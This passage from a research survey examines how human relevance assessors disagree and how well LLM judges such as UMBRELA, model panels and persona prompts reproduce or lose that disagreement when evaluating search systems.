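With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, whereas with the soft label it is lowest when the model's probability of relevance is 0.6. Putting ten copies of the page in the training data, six labelled relevant and four irrelevant, has the same effect. Cabitza and colleagues describe this copying as the easiest way to adopt the strong form, because it works with existing software.

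Soft labels are imprecise when they come from a few people. If 60 percent of a large population would accept a page, five assessors chosen at random will be unanimous about 9 percent of the time, giving a soft label of 0 or 1. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall distribution of answers to their medical questions stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. But even with 15 assessors, the share accepting a single page would have a standard error of about 0.13.

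Recruiting more people doesn't solve the deeper problem that the right prediction depends on why assessors disagree. Six of ten assessors accepted the "jaguar top speed" page. If they disagreed about whether a figure needs a source, 0.6 is a good forecast of the share of searchers the page will satisfy. If some thought of the animal and others of the car, the right probability becomes 1 once the searcher adds the word "animal". If the four rejections were mistakes, the probability should have been 1 from the start.

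A model trained on the soft label learns the same target in all three cases. Testing it against soft labels, which Plank recommends, doesn't reveal the problem, because the model scores best by reproducing the 0.6.

### Correcting the share for slips

If researchers know how often assessors slip, for example from repeat judgments, they can correct the soft label. Suppose a share q of assessors would accept a page on their settled view, and each assessor enters the opposite label with probability e. The observed share of acceptances is

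p = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

The first term counts the people who meant to accept the page and did. The second counts those who meant to reject it but accepted it by mistake. Solving for q gives

q = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 58 of 100 assessors accept the page and e is 0.1, then q = 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. Slips move the observed share towards one half, and the correction reverses this. A page that everyone meant to accept would have an observed share of 0.90 and a corrected share of 1.

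In the first example, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. With 100 assessors, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.05. Dividing by 0.80 increases this to 0.06, three times the size of the correction.

The result also depends on slips being equally common in both directions. TREC's first-pass legal reviewers rejected 22 percent of relevant documents and accepted 4 percent of irrelevant ones. With those rates, the corrected share would be (0.58 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.22 − 0.04), or 0.73.

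Even a perfect correction removes only the average effect of random slips and doesn't identify which labels were slips. It also can't separate ambiguity, perspective and shared misconceptions, since all three affect an assessor's settled view.

### What would a random user think?

Most test collections have only one judgment per document, so researchers can't calculate soft labels for them. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* instead estimates the probability that a random user would find a document relevant, given one assessor's grade. This requires other assessors to judge a sample of the documents again. For each original grade, researchers count how often the second assessor's grade is high enough to satisfy a user.

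The method's main test used a 2013 TREC collection of results from 157 web search engines. Students judged the pages on a four-grade scale, and about 7,000 pages received a second judgment.

| First assessor's grade | Chance that another assessor gives the top grade | Chance that another assessor gives any grade above "not relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Highly relevant | 0.27 | 0.88 |
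| Minimally relevant | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Not relevant | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Assessors often disagreed about which pages deserve the top grade but seldom about whether those pages are relevant at all. The second assessors cannot have entered the wrong label at a uniform rate of 10 percent, because they would then have accepted at least 10 percent of the pages that the first had rejected, and they accepted only 8 percent.

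Researchers can use these probabilities as the gains in nDCG. For users who want only the best pages, a top-graded page then has a gain of 0.53 and a highly relevant page has a gain of 0.27. The sum of the probabilities, without the discount for rank, is the number of top pages that a random user would expect to find. For example, an ideal choice of three search engines per query returned about 13 top pages by the original assessor's labels, but a random user could expect to find only about nine.

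How much these gains changed the system ranking depended on which gains they were compared with. Tau was 0.75 between the ranking they produced and one that rewarded only top-graded pages. It was 0.99 when the comparison was with the common exponential scale, which gives the four grades gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. Those two sets of gains have similar proportions, since a highly relevant page earns 51 percent as much as a top page under the new gains and 43 percent under the exponential scale. Compared with the exponential scale, the new method mainly gave the gains a clear meaning that the conventional ones lack.

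It also made rankings less dependent on the choice of assessors, though not always by much. For one set of Chinese queries, the rankings of 12 systems based on two groups of assessors were almost unrelated when only the top grade counted (tau = 0.06). Tau rose to 0.27 with the probabilities and to 0.72 with simple gains of 2, 1 and 0. But the simple gains give substantial credit for middling pages, so they don't measure how well a system finds the best ones.

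The probabilities combine all the causes of disagreement. The paper recommends removing random mistakes first if possible, but treats the source of the remaining disagreement as irrelevant to the prediction. The probabilities are also averages for each grade, so every top-graded page gets 0.53, whether nearly all readers would accept it or most would reject it. The method therefore allows for disagreement in general but doesn't show which pages people disagree about.

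When several people have judged each document, an evaluation measure can use their agreement directly. *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation* (Maddalena, Roitero and colleagues, 2017) defines an effectiveness metric that takes agreement into account and keeps the multiple judgments for each document. An average grade discards this information. On a scale from 0 to 2, a document that every assessor grades 1 has the same average as one that half the assessors grade 0 and the other half grade 2.

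Maddalena and colleagues also noted that crowdsourcing researchers often assume that agreement indicates quality without checking. A measure that gives more credit for documents people agree on is sensible if most disagreement comes from mistakes, but it would penalise a system for finding documents that only a well-informed minority values.

*AWARE* (Ferrante, Ferro and Maistro, 2017) scores a search system separately against each assessor's labels, then combines the scores. This is close to the strong form of perspectivism, but the combined score can hide which assessors the system serves well. A system that scores 0.9 on six assessors' labels and 0.3 on the other four's has a simple average of 0.66, the same as a system that scores 0.66 on everyone's.

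### Predicting each person's label

A soft label doesn't record who gave which answer, and this can matter when a search system chooses several results. Suppose six of ten people accept page A and six accept page B, so each page has a soft label of 0.6. If the same six people accept both pages, a list with A and B includes a page they accept for only those six, but if the four who reject A all accept B, it includes one for all ten.

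A model of individual annotators can preserve this difference. It predicts one annotator's label for an item, given information about that annotator. The information may be an identifier, personal details such as age, or examples of the person's earlier labels. Averaging the predictions for all annotators gives a soft label, but nobody can recover the individual predictions from it.

Such a model may also filter out some slips, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. But it will learn consistent mistakes, such as an assessor always taking "Norway pine" to mean the Norway spruce, because they are as predictable as judgments based on a well-reasoned standard.

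### The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches in a competition with 15 teams and four datasets, none of which is about search relevance.

| Dataset | Question for annotators | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic is this reply, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 872 |
| Irony | Is this reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 |
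| Paraphrase | How far do two questions paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5? | 500 | 4 |
| *VariErr NLI* | Does a text make a statement true, false or neither? | 500 | 4 |

In the first task, systems predicted the soft label for each item and were scored by how far their prediction was from the real one. For irony, the score is the sum of the gaps for the two answers. If 60 percent of annotators found a reply ironic and a system predicted 90 percent, its score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For the two rating scales, the score also depends on how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 5 instead of 6 adds less to the score than predicting 1. The organisers stopped using cross-entropy for scoring because earlier research had found that it could behave counterintuitively.

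In the second task, systems predicted each annotator's label. The score was the error rate or, for rating scales, the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's actual rating, as a share of the scale's range.

The table compares the best scores with a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better, and they can't be compared across datasets. A second baseline, random guessing, did worse than the first on every dataset in both tasks.

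| Dataset | Soft labels, baseline | Soft labels, best | Individuals, baseline | Individuals, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| *VariErr NLI* | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The Opt-ICL system won overall and had the best scores on the sarcasm and irony datasets. It gave a large language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. A smaller model, twinhter, had the best scores on the other two datasets.

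Individual annotators' labels were hardest to predict for irony. The best system mispredicted 29 percent of the labels, compared with 32 percent for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the task difficult. Gains over the baseline were much larger on the two datasets with only four annotators, but those datasets also included the annotators' written explanations. The three leading systems all used the explanations, so their scores don't show how well they would have done with labels alone.

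Modelling individuals also seems to help when only the soft label matters. The three best systems in the soft-label task all built their soft labels from predictions for individual annotators. In experiments with Opt-ICL, examples of a person's earlier labels helped a great deal, while demographic details made almost no difference. Information about annotators' nationality and ethnicity did help another team's smaller model.

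The competition also rewarded systems for reproducing some errors. For *VariErr NLI*, it scored systems against the first-round labels, including those the annotators later withdrew, so a system that predicted only the labels they kept would have lost points.

Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well the systems would predict a new annotator's labels. This matters for search engines, because they have to serve many people whose judgments they have never recorded.

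Existing relevance judgments are also poorly suited to training models of individuals. TREC usually has one assessor per topic, so if she rejects most of the pages, a model can't distinguish a strict assessor from bad pages. Parry and colleagues' labels are better for this, but their assessors worked in fixed pairs, so each can be compared directly only with their partner and the original NIST assessors.

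## What disagreement disappears when a language model judges relevance?

Predicting each person's label requires judgments from many people. An LLM judge usually supplies one label per document from one model, so disagreement between assessors is lost, whatever its cause. Some of that disagreement is noise, but the rest includes different interpretations of unclear queries and different standards for how good an answer must be. Researchers have measured the loss of these differences far less thoroughly than they have measured how closely models match human labels.

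### How an LLM judge works

The best-known LLM judge is UMBRELA, a free toolkit that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, built to reproduce the method Microsoft's Bing team had described in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences*. Its core is a prompt, which Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, reprint in full. The prompt contains a query, a passage and the four grades of TREC's Deep Learning track. It then tells the model to work in steps:

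1. Consider the intent behind the search.
2. Measure how well the passage matches "a likely intent" of the query.
3. Measure how trustworthy the passage is.
4. Weigh these and output a grade from 0 to 3, without any reasoning.

A program sends this prompt once for each passage. Farzi and Dietz turned off random sampling so that a model would give a passage the same grade each time.

The prompt's wording settles several matters on which people differ. It calls for one likely intent, so a model that takes "jaguar top speed" to be about the animal can grade every passage on that reading, and the output won't show this. It adds trustworthiness, which TREC's grade definitions don't mention. It also describes the grades twice. The first description reserves grade 3 for a passage with the exact answer, while the second gives it to a passage that refers "only and entirely" to the topic. A passage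 devoted to how jaguars run that doesn't give their speed would get a 1 under the first and arguably a 3 under the second.

### Matching labels and matching rankings

Label agreement measures how well an LLM judge's grades match people's, passage by passage, usually with kappa. To measure ranking agreement, researchers score a set of search systems with each set of labels and compare the two orders, usually with Kendall's tau. Farzi and Dietz tried the UMBRELA prompt on models of very different sizes. The table shows their results for 25 queries and 35 systems from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, with GPT-4o figures from Upadhyay and colleagues.

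| Model | Label agreement (kappa, four grades) | Ranking agreement (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.87 |

Between the top and bottom rows, kappa falls by 80 percent and tau by only 5 percent. FLAN-T5-large, a small model by current standards, almost never did better than chance at picking the exact grade, yet it put the systems in nearly the right order. (It was less successful on the 2020 collection, where its tau was 0.72.)

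A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose NIST's assessor gave the passages for one query grades from 0 to 2, and a model gives every passage exactly one grade more. The two never agree on a label. But if grades serve as gains in nDCG, the extra grade adds the same amount to every list of ten passages:

1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + … + 1/log₂11 = 4.54

Every system gains 4.54 before normalisation, and dividing by the best possible total doesn't change their order on that query. Averages over many queries can shift a little, because normalising compresses some queries' scores more than others'. Even so, a judge that is uniformly more generous than people will barely change the ranking.

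A high tau is therefore weak evidence that a model shares people's judgments of particular documents. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of model-made labels for the same queries from 2023 and found that many preserved the ranking but differed in how high their scores were. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, cite a study of conversational systems in which the ranking matched people's perfectly, although agreement on single labels was as low as 0.12 on some measures.

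Newer models haven't obviously closed the gap between the two kinds of agreement. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs for each query to grade passages by matching words, phrases, dates and numbers. On the Deep Learning collections of 2019 to 2021, the programs' averaged grades agreed with NIST's labels about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5's direct judgments did. The programs also ranked the systems with a tau of 0.87 to 0.94. If word matching can equal a frontier model on this test, the remaining disagreement with NIST probably has little to do with how well the judge understands English.

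Tau also looks worse among the strongest systems. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) reports an earlier comparison in which tau was about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, so roughly a quarter of the pairs changed order. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) found that model labels were unfair to top systems and often made a difference between two systems look statistically significant when human labels did not. A shared preference could produce this extra significance, because significance tests measure whether one system beats another consistently across queries. A single judge that prefers one kind of result will favour the same system on query after query.

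### Four auditors and three models

*NormasTCU* allows a closer comparison because several experts judged every query. Four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded 812 pairs of a query and a legal document as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. For 54 percent of the pairs, all the auditors who judged the pair gave it the same grade. For 28 percent, their grades were one step apart, which the study calls weak disagreement. The other 18 percent showed strong disagreement, where at least one auditor chose "irrelevant" and another chose "relevant".

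Nobody had told the auditors what the searchers wanted. One query was just "regimento interno", or rules of procedure. The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later acts have amended both sets. One auditor might accept every related act, another might give amendments only partial credit, and a third might reject anything about the institute. The study attributes such differences to legitimate interpretation. Most of them would count as ambiguity in this report, because one sentence saying which body the searcher meant and another saying how to grade amendments could settle them.

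Three language models then graded the same pairs: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, which specialises in Brazilian Portuguese. Each used two prompts, one asking for a grade and the other for a short reason and then a grade. The table uses a version of kappa that penalises a gap of two grades more than a gap of one.

| Who is compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Auditors with each other | 0.55–0.73 |
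| Models with each other | 0.63–0.91 |
| Models with auditors | 0.32–0.53 |

The 0.91 compares GPT-5 mini with itself under its two prompts, so it measures one model's consistency. But even the least similar pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with any auditor.

The models also called fewer documents irrelevant than the auditors did, 26 to 52 percent compared with 57 to 67 percent. GPT-5 mini gave at least partial credit to about half of the 360 documents that every auditor rejected, and DeepSeek to about a quarter, so agreement with the more lenient auditors can't fully explain the gap. Some of it may arise because auditors had each document's title and summary and could open the full text, whereas the models received only the main text.

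The study also found that when auditors disagreed weakly, the models matched at least one of them 73 to 85 percent of the time. A judge that always answered "partially relevant" would score 100 percent, because every weak disagreement includes that grade, so the figure is poor evidence that the models stay within the range of human opinion.

For nDCG over the first ten results, rankings of 15 search systems based on the models' labels had a tau of 0.81 to 0.92 with the ranking based on the four auditors' average grades. For the share of relevant documents in the first ten, tau was 0.79 to 0.87. More accurate labels did not guarantee a more accurate ranking, since DeepSeek with the simpler prompt had the smallest average error, less than half a grade, but the lowest nDCG tau among the models. Two of the four auditors did much worse than any model on nDCG, with a tau of 0.54, but they had left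 99 and 87 documents unjudged. The two who judged nearly everything scored 0.92 and 0.94, partly because their own grades were included in the average. This is therefore weak evidence that a model is a safer choice than one careful expert.

### When the model is the stricter judge

Language models don't always judge relevance generously. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences*, GPT-4 under one prompt judged 44 percent of documents irrelevant, while TREC's assessors had rejected 33 percent. The agreement rates for each answer imply that GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of the documents TREC accepted and accepted about a tenth of those TREC rejected. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of matching images with captions, the reasoning model o3 was also strict, missing about a third of the pairs that an expert accepted on one dataset.

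Saha and colleagues found both tendencies on the same documents. They used 120 queries from INEX, an evaluation campaign whose assessors had highlighted every relevant passage in Wikipedia articles. A model only had to judge whether each article was relevant.

| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Highly ranked irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90–94% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 20–22% |
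| GPT-4o-mini | 57–64% | 17–19% |

At INEX, people judged a whole article relevant if it contained a single useful passage, so a model with a moderate standard could look strict. This low threshold can't explain why one model accepted nearly all the relevant articles and another little more than half. The choice of model evidently determines much of what counts as relevant.

### Where the labels diverge, and why

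In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) looked for patterns in the disagreement between NIST's assessors and four older models, including GPT-4o. They grouped similar query-passage pairs from two Deep Learning collections and measured agreement within each group. Then they read the ten queries in each collection whose agreement varied most between groups. Many were requests for definitions, were about policies or were ambiguous.

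Some of the models' labels look like plain errors. The query "nonconformity in earth science" names its field, but models treated geological passages as if the searcher had wanted social nonconformity. Other labels seem to reflect a narrower standard. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, NIST's assessor accepted passages on Medicare's coverage of CPAP and BiPAP breathing devices, but the models used a stricter technical definition and rejected them. For "when did rock n roll begin?", the assessor accepted several accounts of the music's origin, whereas models tended either to accept only one answer or to accept loosely related material.

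These examples are helpful but selected. Agreement will vary widely between small groups of passages, so some of the ten most extreme queries will be there by chance. Each query also had only one NIST assessor, so "people accept several accounts" may mean that one person did. Parry and colleagues collected new human labels for the 2019 queries, which could show whether a second person disagrees with NIST on the same passages as the models do.

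A model's reasons for judging a text relevant are harder to check than its labels. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues gave models six worked examples and articles that INEX assessors had found relevant, and asked them to extract the relevant text. On the 2009 queries, about 62 percent of what GPT-4.1-mini extracted lay within the human highlights, and it recovered about 72 percent of the highlighted text. With a different set of examples, the figures were 58 and 81 percent, so the examples partly determined how much the model extracted. The model did worse when the relevant text lay in several separate places. On one set of articles, almost nothing that GPT-4.1-mini or Llama-3.1-8B extracted overlapped with the human highlights.

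A model can therefore give the right label based on the wrong passage. This experiment doesn't show how often that happens, because the models labelled and highlighted in separate runs. It also has no human baseline, because INEX kept only one set of highlights per article. Two people asked to mark the useful parts of a long page would not mark the same sentences either. Kutlu and colleagues found that crowd workers also sometimes give correct labels by accident.

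### Slips, readings and standards

Using one model without random sampling brings e in the earlier variance equation, the part of a label that changes on a second try, close to zero. The judge's leniency (A) and its consistent judgment of each document (I) remain. A becomes part of the overall average and I becomes part of the document's general relevance (D), so the model's leniency and judgments look like facts about the documents.

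The reduction in random slips is the best supported of the three losses, and it is an improvement. In *NormasTCU*, the same model's judgments under two different prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.91, higher than the agreement between any two auditors. The programs that Agichtein and colleagues tested return identical grades on every run, whereas human assessors sometimes gave contradictory labels to the duplicates in TREC's pools. A fair comparison would send the same duplicates to a model, since near-copies differ slightly in wording. A consistent judge also repeats its mistakes. For example, one program for the query "when was the salvation army founded" looks for the years 1865 and 1878. If one of those years were wrong, the program would give credit to every passage that contained it.

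The loss of alternative readings is mostly an inference from how the prompts work. A model that receives "jaguar top speed" ten times without random sampling will not return six readings about the animal and four about the car. The evidence that models settle on one reading is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite. When Keller and colleagues gave four models bare queries, the models called far more passages relevant than people did, which could mean that they accepted anything that fitted any reading. Researchers could test this by giving a model each reading in turn and comparing those labels with its labels for the bare query. If the bare-query labels match the animal labels throughout, the model defaults to that reading, and if they match the higher of the two labels for each passage, it accepts both.

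The measurements of strictness are good, but they describe particular models. Any one model applies something close to a single standard, which may be well outside the human range, as with the documents all four auditors rejected. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) offers a hint that more than noise is lost. Small models trained on human labels for a single query agreed with the remaining human labels at 0.81 to 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, while prompted language models reached only 0.32 to 0.58. The trained models could not have learned to predict an assessor's random slips, so much of the prompted models' disagreement must involve something the assessor did consistently, which might have been her reading of the query, her standard or a repeated mistake.

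Nobody has yet shown the loss of viewpoints in the same way. Dietz and colleagues call it "loss of variety of opinion" and fear that models will reinforce dominant perspectives and mark down unusual but valid results. They cite earlier findings of gender and cultural bias in language models, but they don't measure the loss in relevance judgments and say that doing so would require human judges from varied social and cultural backgrounds. The fear is reasonable, but the loss is likely to matter more for some requests than others, since few people's backgrounds would affect their judgment of whether a page states the year the Salvation Army began.

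### Should a model replace the assessor?

The case for LLM judges has strengthened as the models have improved. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) reported a pilot in which GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC-8's assessors on 90 percent of the documents they had judged irrelevant but only 50 percent of those they had judged relevant. It set out arguments for and against automatic judgment, along with a compromise. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* made a more confident case, using feedback from real Bing searchers to choose the model and prompt. Rahmani and colleagues summarise it as showing that models can identify the best systems as well as human annotators can. Microsoft now uses such judges for Bing. They are fast and cheap enough to label documents that no human budget would cover, many of which would otherwise be assumed irrelevant.

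Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects that a model used to supply relevance labels becomes "a ceiling on performance". Suppose a new system interprets "nonconformity in earth science" correctly and the judging model does not. The model's labels will penalise the system for every good result and make it look worse than a rival that shares the mistake. Soboroff accepts that models have other uses in the assessment process, but does not accept that prompting one for labels is enough.

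A human assessor is also a ceiling, as the earlier comparison with NIST's labels showed, but developers can install only the model in their search engine. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, who argue that models still can't replace human assessors, demonstrated the problem with a run built by the same method that had produced the automatic labels for a 2024 TREC track. Rahmani and colleagues report that the run scored consistently higher on those labels than on human ones.

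Dietz and colleagues, with Clarke among them, repeated the exercise on every system submitted to that track by reordering its results with UMBRELA. The reordered results scored better on human labels, so UMBRELA was useful as a ranker. It was much less useful as a judge of those results, disagreeing with people about which system was better in 18 percent of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 on people's. This is the strongest evidence against using one model both to rank and to judge, because developers are likely to build systems like these next.

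Defenders of LLM judges can reply that TREC never preserved much variety of opinion. Most topics had one assessor, so the relevance judgments already reflected a single reading and standard for each query. *NormasTCU* makes the related point that when a budget allows only one annotator, a model may be a steady substitute for comparing systems by nDCG.

For any single query, the reply is right. It is weaker for a whole collection, because different people judge different topics. Mohtadi and Demartini put the staff of a standard TREC track at six assessors. Return to the earlier example of systems A and B, with an average gap of 0.05 and a random shift on each topic with a standard deviation of 0.15. Now suppose that part of the shift, with a standard deviation of 0.05, is a lasting preference of the judge for one type of system, and therefore the same on every topic that judge handles. The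 variance of the average shift over 50 topics is

0.05²/J + (0.15² − 0.05²)/50

where J is the number of judges, who share the topics equally and have independent preferences. With six judges, B comes out ahead about 4 percent of the time. With one judge it does so about 18 percent of the time, and adding topics hardly helps, because the first term stays the same. The size of the lasting preference is invented, but any such preference weighs more heavily when one judge does all the work. Six models would restore the advantage of six people only if their preferences were as independent, and in *NormasTCU* the models resembled one another more than they resembled any of the auditors.

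## Can a language model reproduce the spread of human judgments?

Researchers have tried four ways to get a range of judgments from language models instead of a single label. They have given one model several personas, questioned several models, asked a model what share of people would choose each answer, and trained a model on one assessor's labels.

| Approach | What varies | Human labels used as a check | Tested on relevance? |
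|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | The role in the prompt | One official label per document | Yes |
| Panels | The model | Three to 100 labels per item | No |
| Predicted shares | Nothing, since the model states a percentage | Several labels per item | No |
| Training on one assessor | The labels the model learns from | The same assessor's other labels | Yes |

The relevance studies had only one human label per document, and the studies with several labels per item were about other tasks, so none of them measured how closely the spread of a model's relevance judgments matches the spread of people's.

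### Personas

Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues tested personas for relevance judgments by adding a line to UMBRELA's prompt that assigned the model a role. They used five roles, three of which changed with the query. The examples below are for the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?"

- Someone close to the query, such as a single parent who campaigns for education reform.
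- An expert in the field, such as a sociology professor who studies education.
- Someone remote from the query, such as a designer of nightclub interiors.
- An evidence checker, who marks down unsupported claims.
- A professional rater, who applies standard web-search guidelines.

Six models took on these roles for 54 mostly short, factual queries from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track and 86 more open-ended ones from a 2024 track. Most models' labels stayed close to those they gave without a persona. When labels did change, they mostly reflected the shifts in strictness, evidence and emphasis mentioned earlier. Giving every persona the same 80-token summary instead of the full document may have limited these effects. For example, an evidence checker can't assess a page's sources if the summary leaves them out.

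The effect of a persona also depended on the model. On the 2020 queries, the persona moved the search system in the same direction under all six models in only seven of the 472 combinations of system and persona. If each model had moved every system up or down at random, about 15 combinations would have matched, or somewhat fewer allowing for systems that didn't move. The "evidence checker" persona therefore doesn't seem to be one point of view that different models share.

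The study couldn't compare personas with matching people because it had no labels from parents, professors or designers, only TREC's official ones. Those labels can't show whether a persona is realistic, because a perfect imitation of a parent who disagrees with NIST's assessor would score lower. GPT-4o agreed less with the official labels under every persona. On the 2020 queries, Qwen-2.5-72B gained most from one set of remote personas, which improved its agreement on 74 percent of the queries. Acting as somebody with an unrelated job is unlikely to bring a model closer to the assessor's view, so a change in how strictly the model judged is a more plausible explanation.

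Mohtadi and colleagues present personas as a way to find search systems whose scores depend on how the judge approaches the task. They do not present them as simulated people, and they cite earlier work in which personas did not reliably reproduce the diversity of human assessors. According to them, *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) gave relevance judges personality traits and reported modest improvements in agreement.

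### Panels and effective votes

A panel of different models could produce a more natural spread if the models judge independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families on natural language inference, the task used in *VariErr NLI*. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and each item had labels from 100 people.

Kohli gave each model a 1 for every item on which it missed the human majority's answer and a 0 for every other item. The correlation between two models' records shows how far they go wrong on the same items. For k models with an average correlation of r, the number of effective votes is

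n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models provide nine effective votes if their errors are unrelated (r = 0) and one if they always err together (r = 1). On the main dataset r was 0.391, so the effective number of votes, n, was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more models of this kind would help little, because n cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from the 100 labels, provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across the three datasets.

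Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when ten open-weight models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Together, the ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

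These counts treat the majority answer as correct, which a minority with good reasons might dispute. Kohli also compared the panel's nine votes with the full spread of human labels, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads with no overlap. The distance averaged 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least.

Part of that rise comes from having only nine votes. If a population were split evenly among three answers, the split among nine people drawn at random would differ from the population's by about 0.18 on average. If 90 percent of the population gave one answer, 7 percent another and 3 percent the third, the average difference would be about 0.10. The models' difference of 0.35 is well above 0.18, so their spread was further from people's than chance would explain.

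Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three researchers and 13 models followed the same written instructions to annotate 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All the models except the oldest agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is 0 when the models all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where human agreement was higher, disagreement among the models averaged 0.075 on texts the three people agreed about and 0.250 on texts they disagreed about.

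The two results are compatible, because a panel can help find disputed items and still get the size of the split wrong. A value of 0.25 is roughly what 13 models produce when two of them dissent. Kohli's panel also disagreed more on items that divided people, with a correlation of 0.30 between the two spreads. A researcher could use a panel to choose documents for human review, but shouldn't take an 11-to-2 vote to mean that 85 percent of people would accept a document.

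A split panel also doesn't show why people disagree. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one study, Krippendorff's alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Those three had written the new instructions themselves, which may have helped them agree. But most recent models also agreed more with the three people, in several cases reaching between 0.54 and 0.64. Much of the disagreement in that study was therefore due to ambiguity.

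Models can also differ mainly in strictness, so that a panel of them acts much like one judge applying several cutoffs. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three models to check answers point by point. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5 percent of the points, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7 percent. The points that both Claude and GPT-5.4 passed made up 52.8 percent of the total, so Claude passed nearly everything that GPT-5.4 did. Gemini failed nearly everything that Claude failed.

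Rahmani and colleagues collected 42 sets of model labels, which could be used to count effective votes for relevance. A fair count would need several human labels per passage, because if one NIST assessor's labels were the only standard, all the models would seem to make the same mistake whenever she read the query in an unusual way.

### Asking for the share

A developer can ask a model to predict what percentage of people would say yes, instead of simulating many people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared it with asking a model ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. The predicted percentage was closer to the true share in more than 90 percent of comparisons.

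Repeatedly sampling a model's answers reproduces human disagreement poorly because it measures something different. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that people disagree because they differ in perception, culture and context, whereas sampling shows how a single model distributes its own answers. They collected 40 answers per text from each of four models. The spread of a model's answers had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of human labels, while a much smaller model trained on human labels for the same task reached 0.47. The texts had only three to five human labels each, so even a perfect forecast of the wider population would have a correlation below 1.

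Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without a prompt to think step by step, with models that developers had trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. They used two measures:

- Whether the model predicts more disagreement for the items that divide people more. This is the correlation between p(1 − p) for the human share p and the same quantity for the model's prediction.
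- How far the predicted share is from the true one. (This is half the score used for irony in the 2025 competition, which counted the gap for both answers.)

Step-by-step prompting improved the chat models' predictions on both measures. The reasoning models did no better than the chat models at predicting which items divide people. On items where at least a third of annotators chose the minority answer, the reasoning models predicted the shares less accurately than the chat models in 82 percent of comparisons. Forcing the reasoning models to reason longer rarely helped.

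In a sample of 40 items on which a reasoning model and a chat model made different predictions, the reasoning model usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took into account how people's backgrounds might differ. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong, encourages the reasoning model's approach.

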